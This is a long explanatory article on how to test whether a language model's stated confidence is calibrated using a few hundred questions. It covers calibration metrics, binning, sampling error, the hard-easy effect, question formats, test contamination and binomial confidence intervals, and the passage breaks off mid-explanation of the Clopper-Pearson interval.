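# Testing whether a language model's confidence is calibrated with a few hundred questions: how many questions and which categories are needed

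## What a calibration evaluation measures

A calibration evaluation tests whether the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. Researchers ask the model a set of questions and have it give each answer with a probability that the answer is correct. They then grade the answers and compare the stated probabilities with the share of answers that were correct. The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence are correct, and its accuracy matches its confidence at the other levels too.

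Language models make mistakes in fluent prose, so an answer's wording is a poor guide to whether it is reliable. A trustworthy probability for each answer would let a user or another program accept some answers and send the rest to a person for checking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The study had more than 6,000 questions after data cleaning. Many calibration studies have between 50 and 500, split across several confidence levels and kinds of question. With 50 questions, a nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy can arise by chance.

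### Stated confidence and correctness

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives in writing, when asked, that its own answer is correct. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for instance, prompts the model for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in a fixed format that a program can read. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1, and took the figure for the favoured option as the confidence. Researchers can also infer confidence from the probabilities a model computes internally for each piece of text, or from how well its repeated answers agree. Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, which companies often withhold.

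These numbers are coarse. On one of their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The numbers also tend to be high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%. Confidences clustered at high values for wrong answers as well as right ones. A few hundred answers will therefore usually be spread very unevenly over a handful of round numbers.

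Each answer is scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This requires questions that can be marked without argument, so *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* kept only trivia questions with short-phrase answers from one of its sources. The evaluation also needs a rule for refusals. The same paper reports that models almost always give a confidence near zero when they decline to answer. If refusals are marked wrong, they count as almost perfectly calibrated responses, and a model that refuses often will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

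### Calibration, bins and the reliability diagram

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the usual formal definition of perfect calibration, which in the present terms reads

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

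No finite test can check this at every value of *p*, since most exact values will occur once or never. Researchers therefore group answers with equal or similar stated confidence into bins and use each bin's accuracy to estimate the probability on the left of the equation. The bins may have equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) or hold equal numbers of answers. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. If a model gives only a few round numbers, each number can be its own bin.

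An invented study of 300 questions will supply most of the arithmetic from here on. The model in it gives six levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | −5.0 |
| 60% | 25 | 14 | 56.0% | +4.0 |
| 70% | 35 | 23 | 65.7% | +4.3 |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75.0% | +5.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 85 | 85.0% | +5.0 |
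| 95% | 60 | 55 | 91.7% | +3.3 |
| All | 300 | 233 | 77.7% | +3.8 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy column against the confidence column for each bin. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces this kind of plot to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here, five of the six points lie below. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, which matters a good deal in small studies. The point for the 50% level is based on 20 questions and the point for the 90% level on 100, but they look equally reliable on the plot.

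### From the table to single numbers

Write $n$ for the number of questions, $p_i$ for the stated confidence on question $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 or 0. The calibration gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i).$$

If the example's stated confidences were accurate, the model would have about 10 correct answers at the 50% level, 15 at the 60% level, and 24.5, 48, 90 and 57 at the four higher levels, for a total of 244.5 out of 300, or 81.5%. It answered 233 correctly, or 77.7%. The gap is 11.5 answers, or +3.8 percentage points, where a positive gap means the model is overconfident. Michael and colleagues call this gap "overconfidence", while Guo and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference within a single bin.

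A gap of zero does not guarantee calibration, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling between bins by dropping the signs. It is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

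where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. In the example the bins miss by 1, 1, 1.5, 3, 5 and 2 answers. That adds up to 13.5 answers in 300, an ECE of 4.5 points.

The ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. If the 50% and 60% levels share a bin, the extra correct answer at 50% offsets the missing one at 60%, and the ECE drops to 3.8 points although the model's answers are the same. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples because chance deviations in either direction count as error.

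The third measure, the Brier score, needs no bins at all. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A correct answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so a few confident mistakes weigh heavily. Suppose an answer has a true probability $q$ of being correct and the model gives $p$. The expected score is then

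$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. A model cannot improve its expected score by shading its confidence up or down from the true probability. The example's Brier score is 0.161.

The Brier score also depends on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. Wang and colleagues point out that a model has an ECE of zero if it always gives the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example, a constant 77.7% would give an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.173, and nobody could use it to decide which answers to check. Something close to this happens in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got only 28% right. Stated confidence had a low ECE because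 it clustered near 28%. Another signal, behavioural consensus, had a higher ECE but separated right answers from wrong ones far better, and it had the lowest Brier score of the signals.

The invented model has a mean stated confidence of 81.5%, an accuracy of 77.7%, a gap of +3.8 points and an ECE of 4.5 points. It was therefore overconfident on average on these 300 questions. Whether it is overconfident in general is harder to say, and the later sections work towards an answer.

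### These questions and the wider population

People seldom care about the particular questions in a test. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from the Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions to explain that the number is worth reporting because everyone expects it to carry over to other questions. The target population is the wider set of questions that researchers want to draw a conclusion about, such as all short factual questions about medicine or everything that customers ask a particular support service.

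*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, draws this distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed set of questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" across the broader universe of similar questions. The intervals around generalized accuracy are wider because they must also allow for the selection of the questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. Likewise, a calibration gap of +3.8 points on 300 questions is the actual result for those questions but only an estimate for the population they represent.

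Generalizing from a set of test questions to the target population requires an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This is convenient but untrue for questions that someone wrote by hand or picked because earlier models failed on them. The resulting formulas measure random sampling error, but not bias in how the questions were written or chosen, such as a writer's preference for trick questions. A study has to argue separately that its questions resemble its target population.

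### Sampling error, confidence intervals and power

Sampling error is the difference between a result on a sample and the value in the population, caused only by which questions the sample happened to include. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that answers 20 questions at 50% confidence gets 10 right on average, but it gets exactly 10 right in only about 18% of samples. In the rest, the bin looks at least slightly miscalibrated, as the 50% bin in the table does with 11 correct answers.

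A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate to allow for this. The "confidence" in the name is a statistical term, unrelated to the confidence the model states. For large samples, Miller takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent questions the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 233 correct out of 300, the standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 82%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that if researchers repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. This interval also covers only accuracy, and judging overconfidence requires an interval around the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

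Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the model is overconfident by four points across the whole target population. The power of a 300-question test is then the share of possible 300-question samples that would show a gap large enough to rule out zero. If the power is one half, the study misses a real four-point gap half the time, so a finding of "no significant overconfidence" is only weak evidence that no such gap exists. Power depends on the size of the effect, which is why Miller recommends calculating it before running the test. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites earlier work showing that many standard test sets in language processing are too small for the effects that papers claim from them.

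*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested models on only 47 trick questions in three passes, which left about 40 to 50 valid responses for each setting. The ECE was 0.050 with a medium allowance of reasoning, with a standard deviation of 0.049 between the three passes, and 0.044 without reasoning. The paper describes the two results as indistinguishable and its ECE figures as "indicative rather than precise". If anything, this understates the uncertainty, because all three passes used the same 47 questions and the standard deviation therefore excludes variation from the choice of questions.

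### Why the samples stay small

More questions would help, but they are usually too expensive to obtain. Bowyer and colleagues observe that the large public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mostly cover fairly simple tasks that many models have largely mastered, so researchers turn to specialised questions that need expert labels. CUAD, which tests understanding of legal contracts, has 510 documents. Law students annotated them and experienced attorneys reviewed the work, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. FrontierMath drew on more than 60 expert mathematicians and had around 300 problems.

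Keeping test questions secret adds to the expense. Questions that reach the public internet can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then reproduce the answers from memory. Some researchers therefore write new questions and keep them private. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 such questions. In a new NIST program, outside experts can contribute datasets that the agency withholds from model developers and uses to test their models, according to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a July 2026 trade-press report from PYMNTS.

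Cleaning the data then reduces the number of questions. Michael and colleagues started with 230 logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and ended with 86, because they dropped unusable responses and kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully.

Even large question sets leave small groups when divided into categories. The 300 problems of FrontierMath covered 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. LiveBench, which is updated frequently, averaged 55 examples per task when Bowyer and colleagues counted. A calibration study also divides its questions by confidence. If the 300 questions in the invented example were spread evenly over five subjects, each subject would have only four questions at the 50% level.

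## Choosing the kinds of question

A model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on which questions it is asked. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found an average gap of nine points, but with overconfidence on some of their six question sets and underconfidence on others.

Four of the sets were ordinary tests: true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions with four options (SciQ), reading comprehension from the American college entrance exam (SAT-EN) and logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT-AR). For the fifth, HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and asked the model only for its confidence in each. They built the sixth, LifeEval, themselves. The table shows the paper's results for each set, averaged over the 11 models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

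| Question set | Questions after cleaning | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |

These models would have appeared underconfident if tested only on the science and reading questions, and badly overconfident if tested only on the logic puzzles. The overall figure depends on the mix of questions, two thirds of which come from BoolQ and HaluEval. Weighting the rows by their number of questions gives a confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%. Both are lower than the paper's overall figures of 88% and 79%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is still nine points.

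How hard a question set is also depends on the model. On the 86 logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-o3 both had a mean confidence of about 81%, but Sonnet answered 42% correctly and o3 97%. Sonnet was therefore overconfident by 39 points and o3 underconfident by 15. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a set that was hard for most of them may be easy for their successors.

Data cleaning also changes the mix. If long or difficult logic puzzles produced more broken responses, the 86 left after cleaning are easier than the original 230. Across all the sets, the researchers dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. These answers probably carried low confidence, so dropping them may make a model look surer than it was. A small study should decide beforehand how to handle broken and hedged responses, and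 report the results with and without the exclusions.

### LifeEval: one task at many levels of difficulty

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in subject, length and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them cannot show which of these changed the gap. LifeEval varies the difficulty and keeps the task the same. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model must guess his age at death and give the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. The questions vary in the person's sex, the minimum age and the permitted error, or radius, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

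The score for each guess comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of $k$ years and a radius of $r$, the true probability of success is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached the minimum age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Confidence can then be compared with a known probability instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome, which removes one source of chance variation. The tables also give the best score that any guess could achieve on each question. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus this maximum, so the difficulty of a question is known before any model answers it.

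At a radius of one year, the hardest version of the task, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their true probability of success was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. At twenty years, the easiest version, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. This is the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence on hard questions shrinks or turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82.

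The size of the effect varied widely between models. The researchers regressed overconfidence on difficulty for each model. If a model makes near-optimal guesses, a coefficient of 0 means its confidence falls as much as the true probability does when questions get harder, and a coefficient of 1 means its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The average was 0.73 for the ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

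Michael and colleagues acknowledge that LifeEval's uniformity limits what it can establish, because a model that handles actuarial uncertainty well may still misjudge its knowledge of chemistry. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader but less controlled comparison of 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains. Its standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests, and its hard tasks from recent benchmarks meant to challenge the best models. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard tasks for all 12 models, rising on average from about 20 points to 42. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from slight underconfidence (−2.5 points) to overconfidence of 19.6 points, and GPT 5.2 mini went from 10.8 points to 37.2.

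The direction of that change is better evidence than the size of the gaps, because part of each gap may come from how the confidence ratings were converted. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. This turns an 8 into 78%, but a model that gives itself 8 out of 10 has not claimed a 78% chance of being right. The hard tasks also differ from the standard ones in content and format.

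### Three explanations of the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Most such studies used questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%.

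One explanation is that confidence responds too little to difficulty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on one set of questions and a 90% chance on another, but its confidence rises only half as much, from 67.5% to 82.5%. It is then overconfident by 7.5 points on the hard set and underconfident by 7.5 points on the easy one. Claude Haiku 3's near-constant confidence on LifeEval is an extreme case.

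Random error in reported confidence can produce the pattern through regression to the mean, without any such systematic fault, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994. If confidence is a noisy reading of the chance of being right, a set of questions with unusually low accuracy will usually have a mean confidence that is also low, but less extreme. The ends of the scale add to this effect, because someone who is certain of an answer can only report too little confidence, and someone who is purely guessing between two options can only report too much. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson used their own data on people to estimate a random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. This error alone would create overconfidence of about 6 points where accuracy is 50% and underconfidence of 6 points where it is 100%.

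These two explanations overlap, and Michael and colleagues combine them. They think confidence responds less than accuracy because it is a noisy signal. The difference still matters when using the numbers, because averaging several reports of confidence would reduce random error but would do little for a model that gives 80% for every question.

The third explanation is the way questions are chosen. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that people rely on cues that usually work, such as guessing that a city they have heard of is the larger of two. Question writers like surprising facts, which are often cases where the usual cue fails. People's confidence then matches how well the cue works in ordinary life, but their accuracy is lower because the questions include more exceptions. To avoid this, researchers define a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000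 inhabitants, and draw the items from it at random.

Random selection reduced overconfidence in early studies, but Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the randomly selected questions were simply easier. Juslin and colleagues tested this objection on 130 sets of results from studies of people. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of selection, but accuracy was 64% on the 95 sets with hand-picked questions and 72% on the 35 with random ones. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by 9 points for hand-picked questions and 1 point for random ones. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets, matched at about 65% accuracy, the gap was still 10 points for hand-picked questions and 5 for random ones, which suggests that selection matters beyond its effect on difficulty. However, the comparison is between different studies, and about half of the random sets came from their own laboratory.

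Biased selection is a poor explanation for the LifeEval results, because the questions vary sex, age and radius systematically and nobody picked them for being surprising. It is a much more plausible explanation for results on a benchmark whose makers kept the questions that earlier models got wrong. A new model may share those models' mistaken associations, and it will then be confident in its wrong answers.

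### Difficulty and accuracy need separate data

Researchers often sort questions into hard and easy after seeing the results. This creates a hard-easy effect even in a model with no fault at all. Suppose that the 300 questions of the invented study came from 30 topics with ten questions each, and that a perfectly calibrated model had an 80% chance of answering every question and always stated 80%. No topic is harder than another. By chance, however, the model will get seven or fewer right in some topics and nine or ten right in others:

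| Correct answers in the topic | Expected number of topics | Stated confidence | Average accuracy | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer ("hard") | 9.7 | 80% | 65.0% | +15.0 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 80% | 80.0% | 0.0 |
| 9 or 10 ("easy") | 11.3 | 80% | 92.9% | −12.9 |

The model's apparent overconfidence of 15 points on hard topics and underconfidence of 13 points on easy ones are entirely artifacts of the calculation. The same accuracy scores are used to sort topics by difficulty and are subtracted from confidence to get the gap. If the model scores low on a topic by chance, that topic is therefore classed as hard and the model also looks overconfident on it.

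Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives the general result. Write $f$ for the mean confidence on a test and $d$ for the accuracy. Across a series of tests,

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\operatorname{cov}(d,f)-\operatorname{var}(d).$$

A negative covariance means that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. The covariance is always negative if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This is nearly guaranteed in small tests, because accuracy is an average of zeros and ones and varies more than an average of stated confidences. Merkle concludes that almost any judge, perfect or awful, will show the effect, so we can't infer from it how the judge arrives at a confidence.

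Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty with something other than the answers being scored. In the example, they could rank the topics by the first five answers and calculate the gap from the other five. Expected accuracy on those other five would be 80% in every group, and the false pattern would disappear apart from sampling error. Juslin and colleagues applied this kind of split, borrowed from Klayman and others, to 17 sets of their own data. The slope of overconfidence against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.42, and then to −0.20 after a further correction for the ends of the scale. The interval for that last slope included zero, although they caution that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined.

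Splitting only 300 questions leaves few in each part. Expert ratings of difficulty, made before the test, need less data. Using other models' accuracy on the same questions also needs less, but the logic puzzles showed that a question's difficulty for one model can be a poor predictor of its difficulty for another. LifeEval's life tables are better than either, so its results hold up against Merkle's criticism, but few subjects have anything comparable. The pattern across the six question sets is weaker evidence because accuracy determines which sets count as hard.

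### Random sampling or targeted categories

Random sampling from the target population is the obvious choice when the goal is a single number for that population. A company with a log of customer questions can draw 300 of them at random and use the calibration gap in the sample to estimate the gap for the whole log, without bias from the researchers' choice of questions. The sample has to come from the population the study is about, because a random sample from a public benchmark represents that benchmark, including whatever selection its makers applied.

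Random samples also have a practical weakness. If most customer questions are easy, most of the sample will be easy, and the rare legal or medical question that worries the company may appear twice or never. Targeted categories guarantee some questions of each kind. How many each category needs is a matter for a later section, but any overall figure will require weights, and the weights can change its sign. Take the 11-model averages for science trivia (−5.2 points) and logic puzzles (+25.5):

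- With equal numbers of each, the overall gap is +10.1 points.
- If science makes up 80% of real use, the gap is +0.9.
- If science makes up 95%, it is −3.7.

A study with targeted categories should therefore report each category separately and combine them only with shares taken from the target population.

Categories are usually based on subject, but that may not be the best choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also examined how well a model's self-ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The most useful kind of rating had no clear link to a task's subject, but it did differ between factual recall and multi-step reasoning. Failures were easier to predict on recall tasks, where ratings of confidence and ability worked best. On reasoning tasks, the best predictor was usually how much effort the model reported. These results concern separating right answers from wrong ones,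 not calibration itself, but they are a good reason to include both recall and reasoning questions if the target population contains both.

### Multiple choice, open answers and other formats

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, and the results leave no room for argument. A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% right by guessing if there are four options, and about 50% if there are two. If the probabilities for the options must add up to 1, the option the model rates most likely must also have a probability of at least 25% or 50%. The confidence bins below that level stay empty, which leaves more answers for the others, but the test cannot show how the model behaves when it is very likely to be wrong.

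The same facts can give very different results in open and multiple-choice formats. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) took 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and asked each one twice, first as an open question and then with the correct answer listed among three false ones.

| Model | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, four options | ECE, open | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
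| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

GPT-4o was severely miscalibrated on open questions but almost perfectly calibrated when it was given options to choose from. Guessing explains only part of this change. If the model had kept its 35.1% accuracy from the open questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have reached only 51.4%, so the options must also have helped it recognise answers or rule out bad ones. Another language model wrote the false options, and some of them may have been easy to reject. The models are old now, but the comparison still shows that good calibration on multiple choice doesn't establish good calibration on open questions. Format affected calibration far more than subject did. For open questions, the average ECE over six models was 0.72 for people, dates and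 numbers and 0.64 for places. With options, it was between 0.22 and 0.32.

Open questions are closer to how most people use these systems, and guessing gets far fewer of them right than it does with multiple choice, but the answers are harder to mark. Chhikara used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found substantial agreement with human markers in a small check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even a low error rate matters when the gap between confidence and accuracy is a few points. The invented model's stated confidences imply 244.5 correct answers. If it had really given that many and the judge had wrongly rejected 5% of them, about 12 correct answers would have been counted as wrong, enough to account for the study's entire gap of 11.5. People should therefore check a sample of the marks, especially high-confidence answers that the judge marked wrong.

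A third option is to ask for numerical ranges. Researchers fix a confidence level, such as 90%, and ask the model for a range that contains the true value with that probability. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with estimation problems such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer in 63% of cases at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, so asking for more certainty hardly widened them.

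This format is attractive for a small study because the researchers choose the confidence level, so 300 questions at 90% all fall in one bin. But it works only for numerical answers, and it tests something slightly different. Juslin and colleagues note that people, too, are more overconfident with ranges than with other formats. The results of the two methods should not be averaged together.

Researchers can also supply the answers, as in HaluEval, and choose in advance what share are correct. Accuracy is then the same for every model, whatever its skill. In HaluEval, 52% of the answers were correct, and mean confidence was 54% for GPT-o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt presented the answers as the model's own earlier work, but it is not known whether models judge such answers the same way as ones they have just produced. This format therefore suits a study of fact-checking better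 than one of question answering.

### Unanswerable questions

Some users ask about events that never happened or facts that nobody knows. These questions test whether the model's confidence drops when there is no answer to find, which ordinary trivia cannot do. But they fit badly into the usual scoring, because every substantive answer is wrong and the only calibrated confidence is 0%.

Suppose researchers add 60 unanswerable questions to the invented study. If the model declines them all with a confidence of 0%, and the researchers mark these responses as wrong, the calibration gap falls from +3.8 to +3.2 points, even though the original 300 answers are unchanged. If the model instead makes up an answer each time at 80% confidence, the gap rises to +16.5 points. The overall gap would then depend largely on the share of unanswerable questions, which researchers usually decide for themselves.

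It is simplest to keep unanswerable questions in a separate category and report how often the model declines and how confident it is when it does not. Alternatively, researchers can accept "this has no answer" as the correct response and ask for the model's confidence in that verdict. They then have to mix in answerable questions, since a model could otherwise score perfectly by always giving that response. Unanswerable questions are not necessarily hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included a task called Known Unknowns, which they class as a test of hallucination, and average accuracy on it was 88%.

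### Filling the low and middle bins

In the invented study, 220 of the 300 answers have a stated confidence of 80% or more, and only 20 are at the 50% level. With the same mix of questions, the researchers would need about 900 to get 60 answers at that level. Choosing harder questions can fill the lower bins with fewer questions in total, but only if the model states lower confidence on them. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B got 38% right and had a mean confidence of 90%. More puzzles of that kind would have added wrong answers to the top bins and left the low ones nearly empty.

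A pilot run can show which kinds of question the model answers with middling confidence, so that researchers can include more of them. They may also select individual questions by stated confidence, as long as they ignore whether the answers were correct. Taking a larger random share of the answers given at 60% confidence still allows a fair estimate of accuracy at that level, but favouring the ones the model got wrong would bias it. If the model's confidence changes between runs, the researchers should either score the answers they used for the selection or use the new run's confidence and accept a less even spread of confidence levels.

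This kind of selection distorts the overall figures. If the invented study had 50 questions at each of its six levels, with the accuracy at each level unchanged, the gap would be +2.8 points instead of +3.8. Weighting each level by its share in the target population corrects this. The extra effort is worthwhile for finding out how often the model is right when it says 60%, since that requires answers at 60%. If only the average gap in ordinary use matters, a plain random sample is better, even if its low bins are almost empty.

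### Public or private questions

Public questions cost little, and other researchers can check the marking and run new models on the same set. However, a model may have memorised the answers in training, which would raise its accuracy. Its confidence may or may not rise too, so memorisation can push the calibration gap in either direction.

LifeEval provides a rare chance to examine this because its life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read all 8,261 responses for signs that a model was using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22% of them. The share was zero for Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o but above 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the 4,188 responses without such evidence, so exposure did not cause it.

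Exposure may still have lowered some models' calibration errors. The three models with the most evidence of exposure, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, also had the three lowest calibration errors on LifeEval, between 0.025 and 0.031. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an error of 0.040 with strong evidence of exposure in only one response, so familiarity with the tables was not essential to a good result. Each of the three exposed models had only 35 to 45 responses without signs of exposure, too few to establish how well calibrated it would have been on unfamiliar material.

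Private questions, such as ConfidenceBench's 200 in four categories, avoid most of this, but readers then have to trust the authors about the wording, the marking and the balance of difficulty. Publishing a few sample questions and the full selection rules partly makes up for this. The authors can also publish the stated confidence and the mark for every question without its text, which lets others recalculate the gap, the ECE and the Brier score.

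## Putting intervals on the accuracy in each confidence bin

Each point on a reliability diagram depends on the answers in a single bin, and a study of a few hundred questions may have only 20 or 30 answers in a bin. The invented model got 11 of the 20 answers it gave at 50% confidence right, which is 55%. An interval around that 55% gives the range of true accuracies that could plausibly have produced it.

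### A bin as a binomial sample

Let $\theta$ be the accuracy the model would show at one confidence level across the whole target population. Suppose the $n$ questions in the bin are independent draws from that population, and each has one answer, marked right or wrong. The number of correct answers, $S$, then has a binomial distribution:

$$P(S=s)=\binom{n}{s}\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}.$$

The questions can differ in difficulty. The model may be almost sure to get one right and have a 20% chance on another, but it still has probability $\theta$ of correctly answering a question drawn at random. This also holds for a bin that covers several confidence levels, where $\theta$ is an average over those levels. Independence matters more, because the model's answers to ten questions about one passage tend to be right or wrong together, which would make the intervals below too narrow.

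### The textbook interval and where it fails

The textbook interval, used earlier for the overall accuracy, is $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where $\hat\theta=s/n$ is the observed accuracy. It relies on a normal approximation. For 11 correct out of 20 it gives 33% to 77%, which looks reasonable, but for 19 out of 20 it gives 85% to 105%, which extends past 100%. For 20 out of 20 the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. Because the formula calculates the uncertainty from the observed accuracy, it gives no uncertainty for a sample without mistakes, even if the model avoided them by luck.

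Bowyer and colleagues found both faults, impossible values and zero width, in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed answers, still gives a zero-width interval when every observed answer is correct, because every new sample is then all correct too.

Calibration studies are especially prone to this problem because models give most of their answers at high confidence. If the true accuracy at some confidence level is 95%, a sample of 20 answers has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes, and the textbook interval misses the true accuracy in every such sample.

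### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of $\theta$ instead of the observed accuracy. It keeps every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat\theta-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic equation gives the two ends:

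$$\frac{\hat\theta+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval's centre moves from the observed accuracy towards 50%, and its ends can't go below 0% or above 100%. The first inequality also gives a quick calibration check, because a stated confidence lies inside the interval exactly when it satisfies that inequality. For a stated confidence of 80% and 60 answers, the right-hand side is 10.1 points. The invented model's accuracy at that level is 5 points from 80%, so 80% is inside the interval.

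The Clopper-Pearson interval works with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the value of $\theta$ at which $s$ or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which $s$ or fewer would. Both are quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

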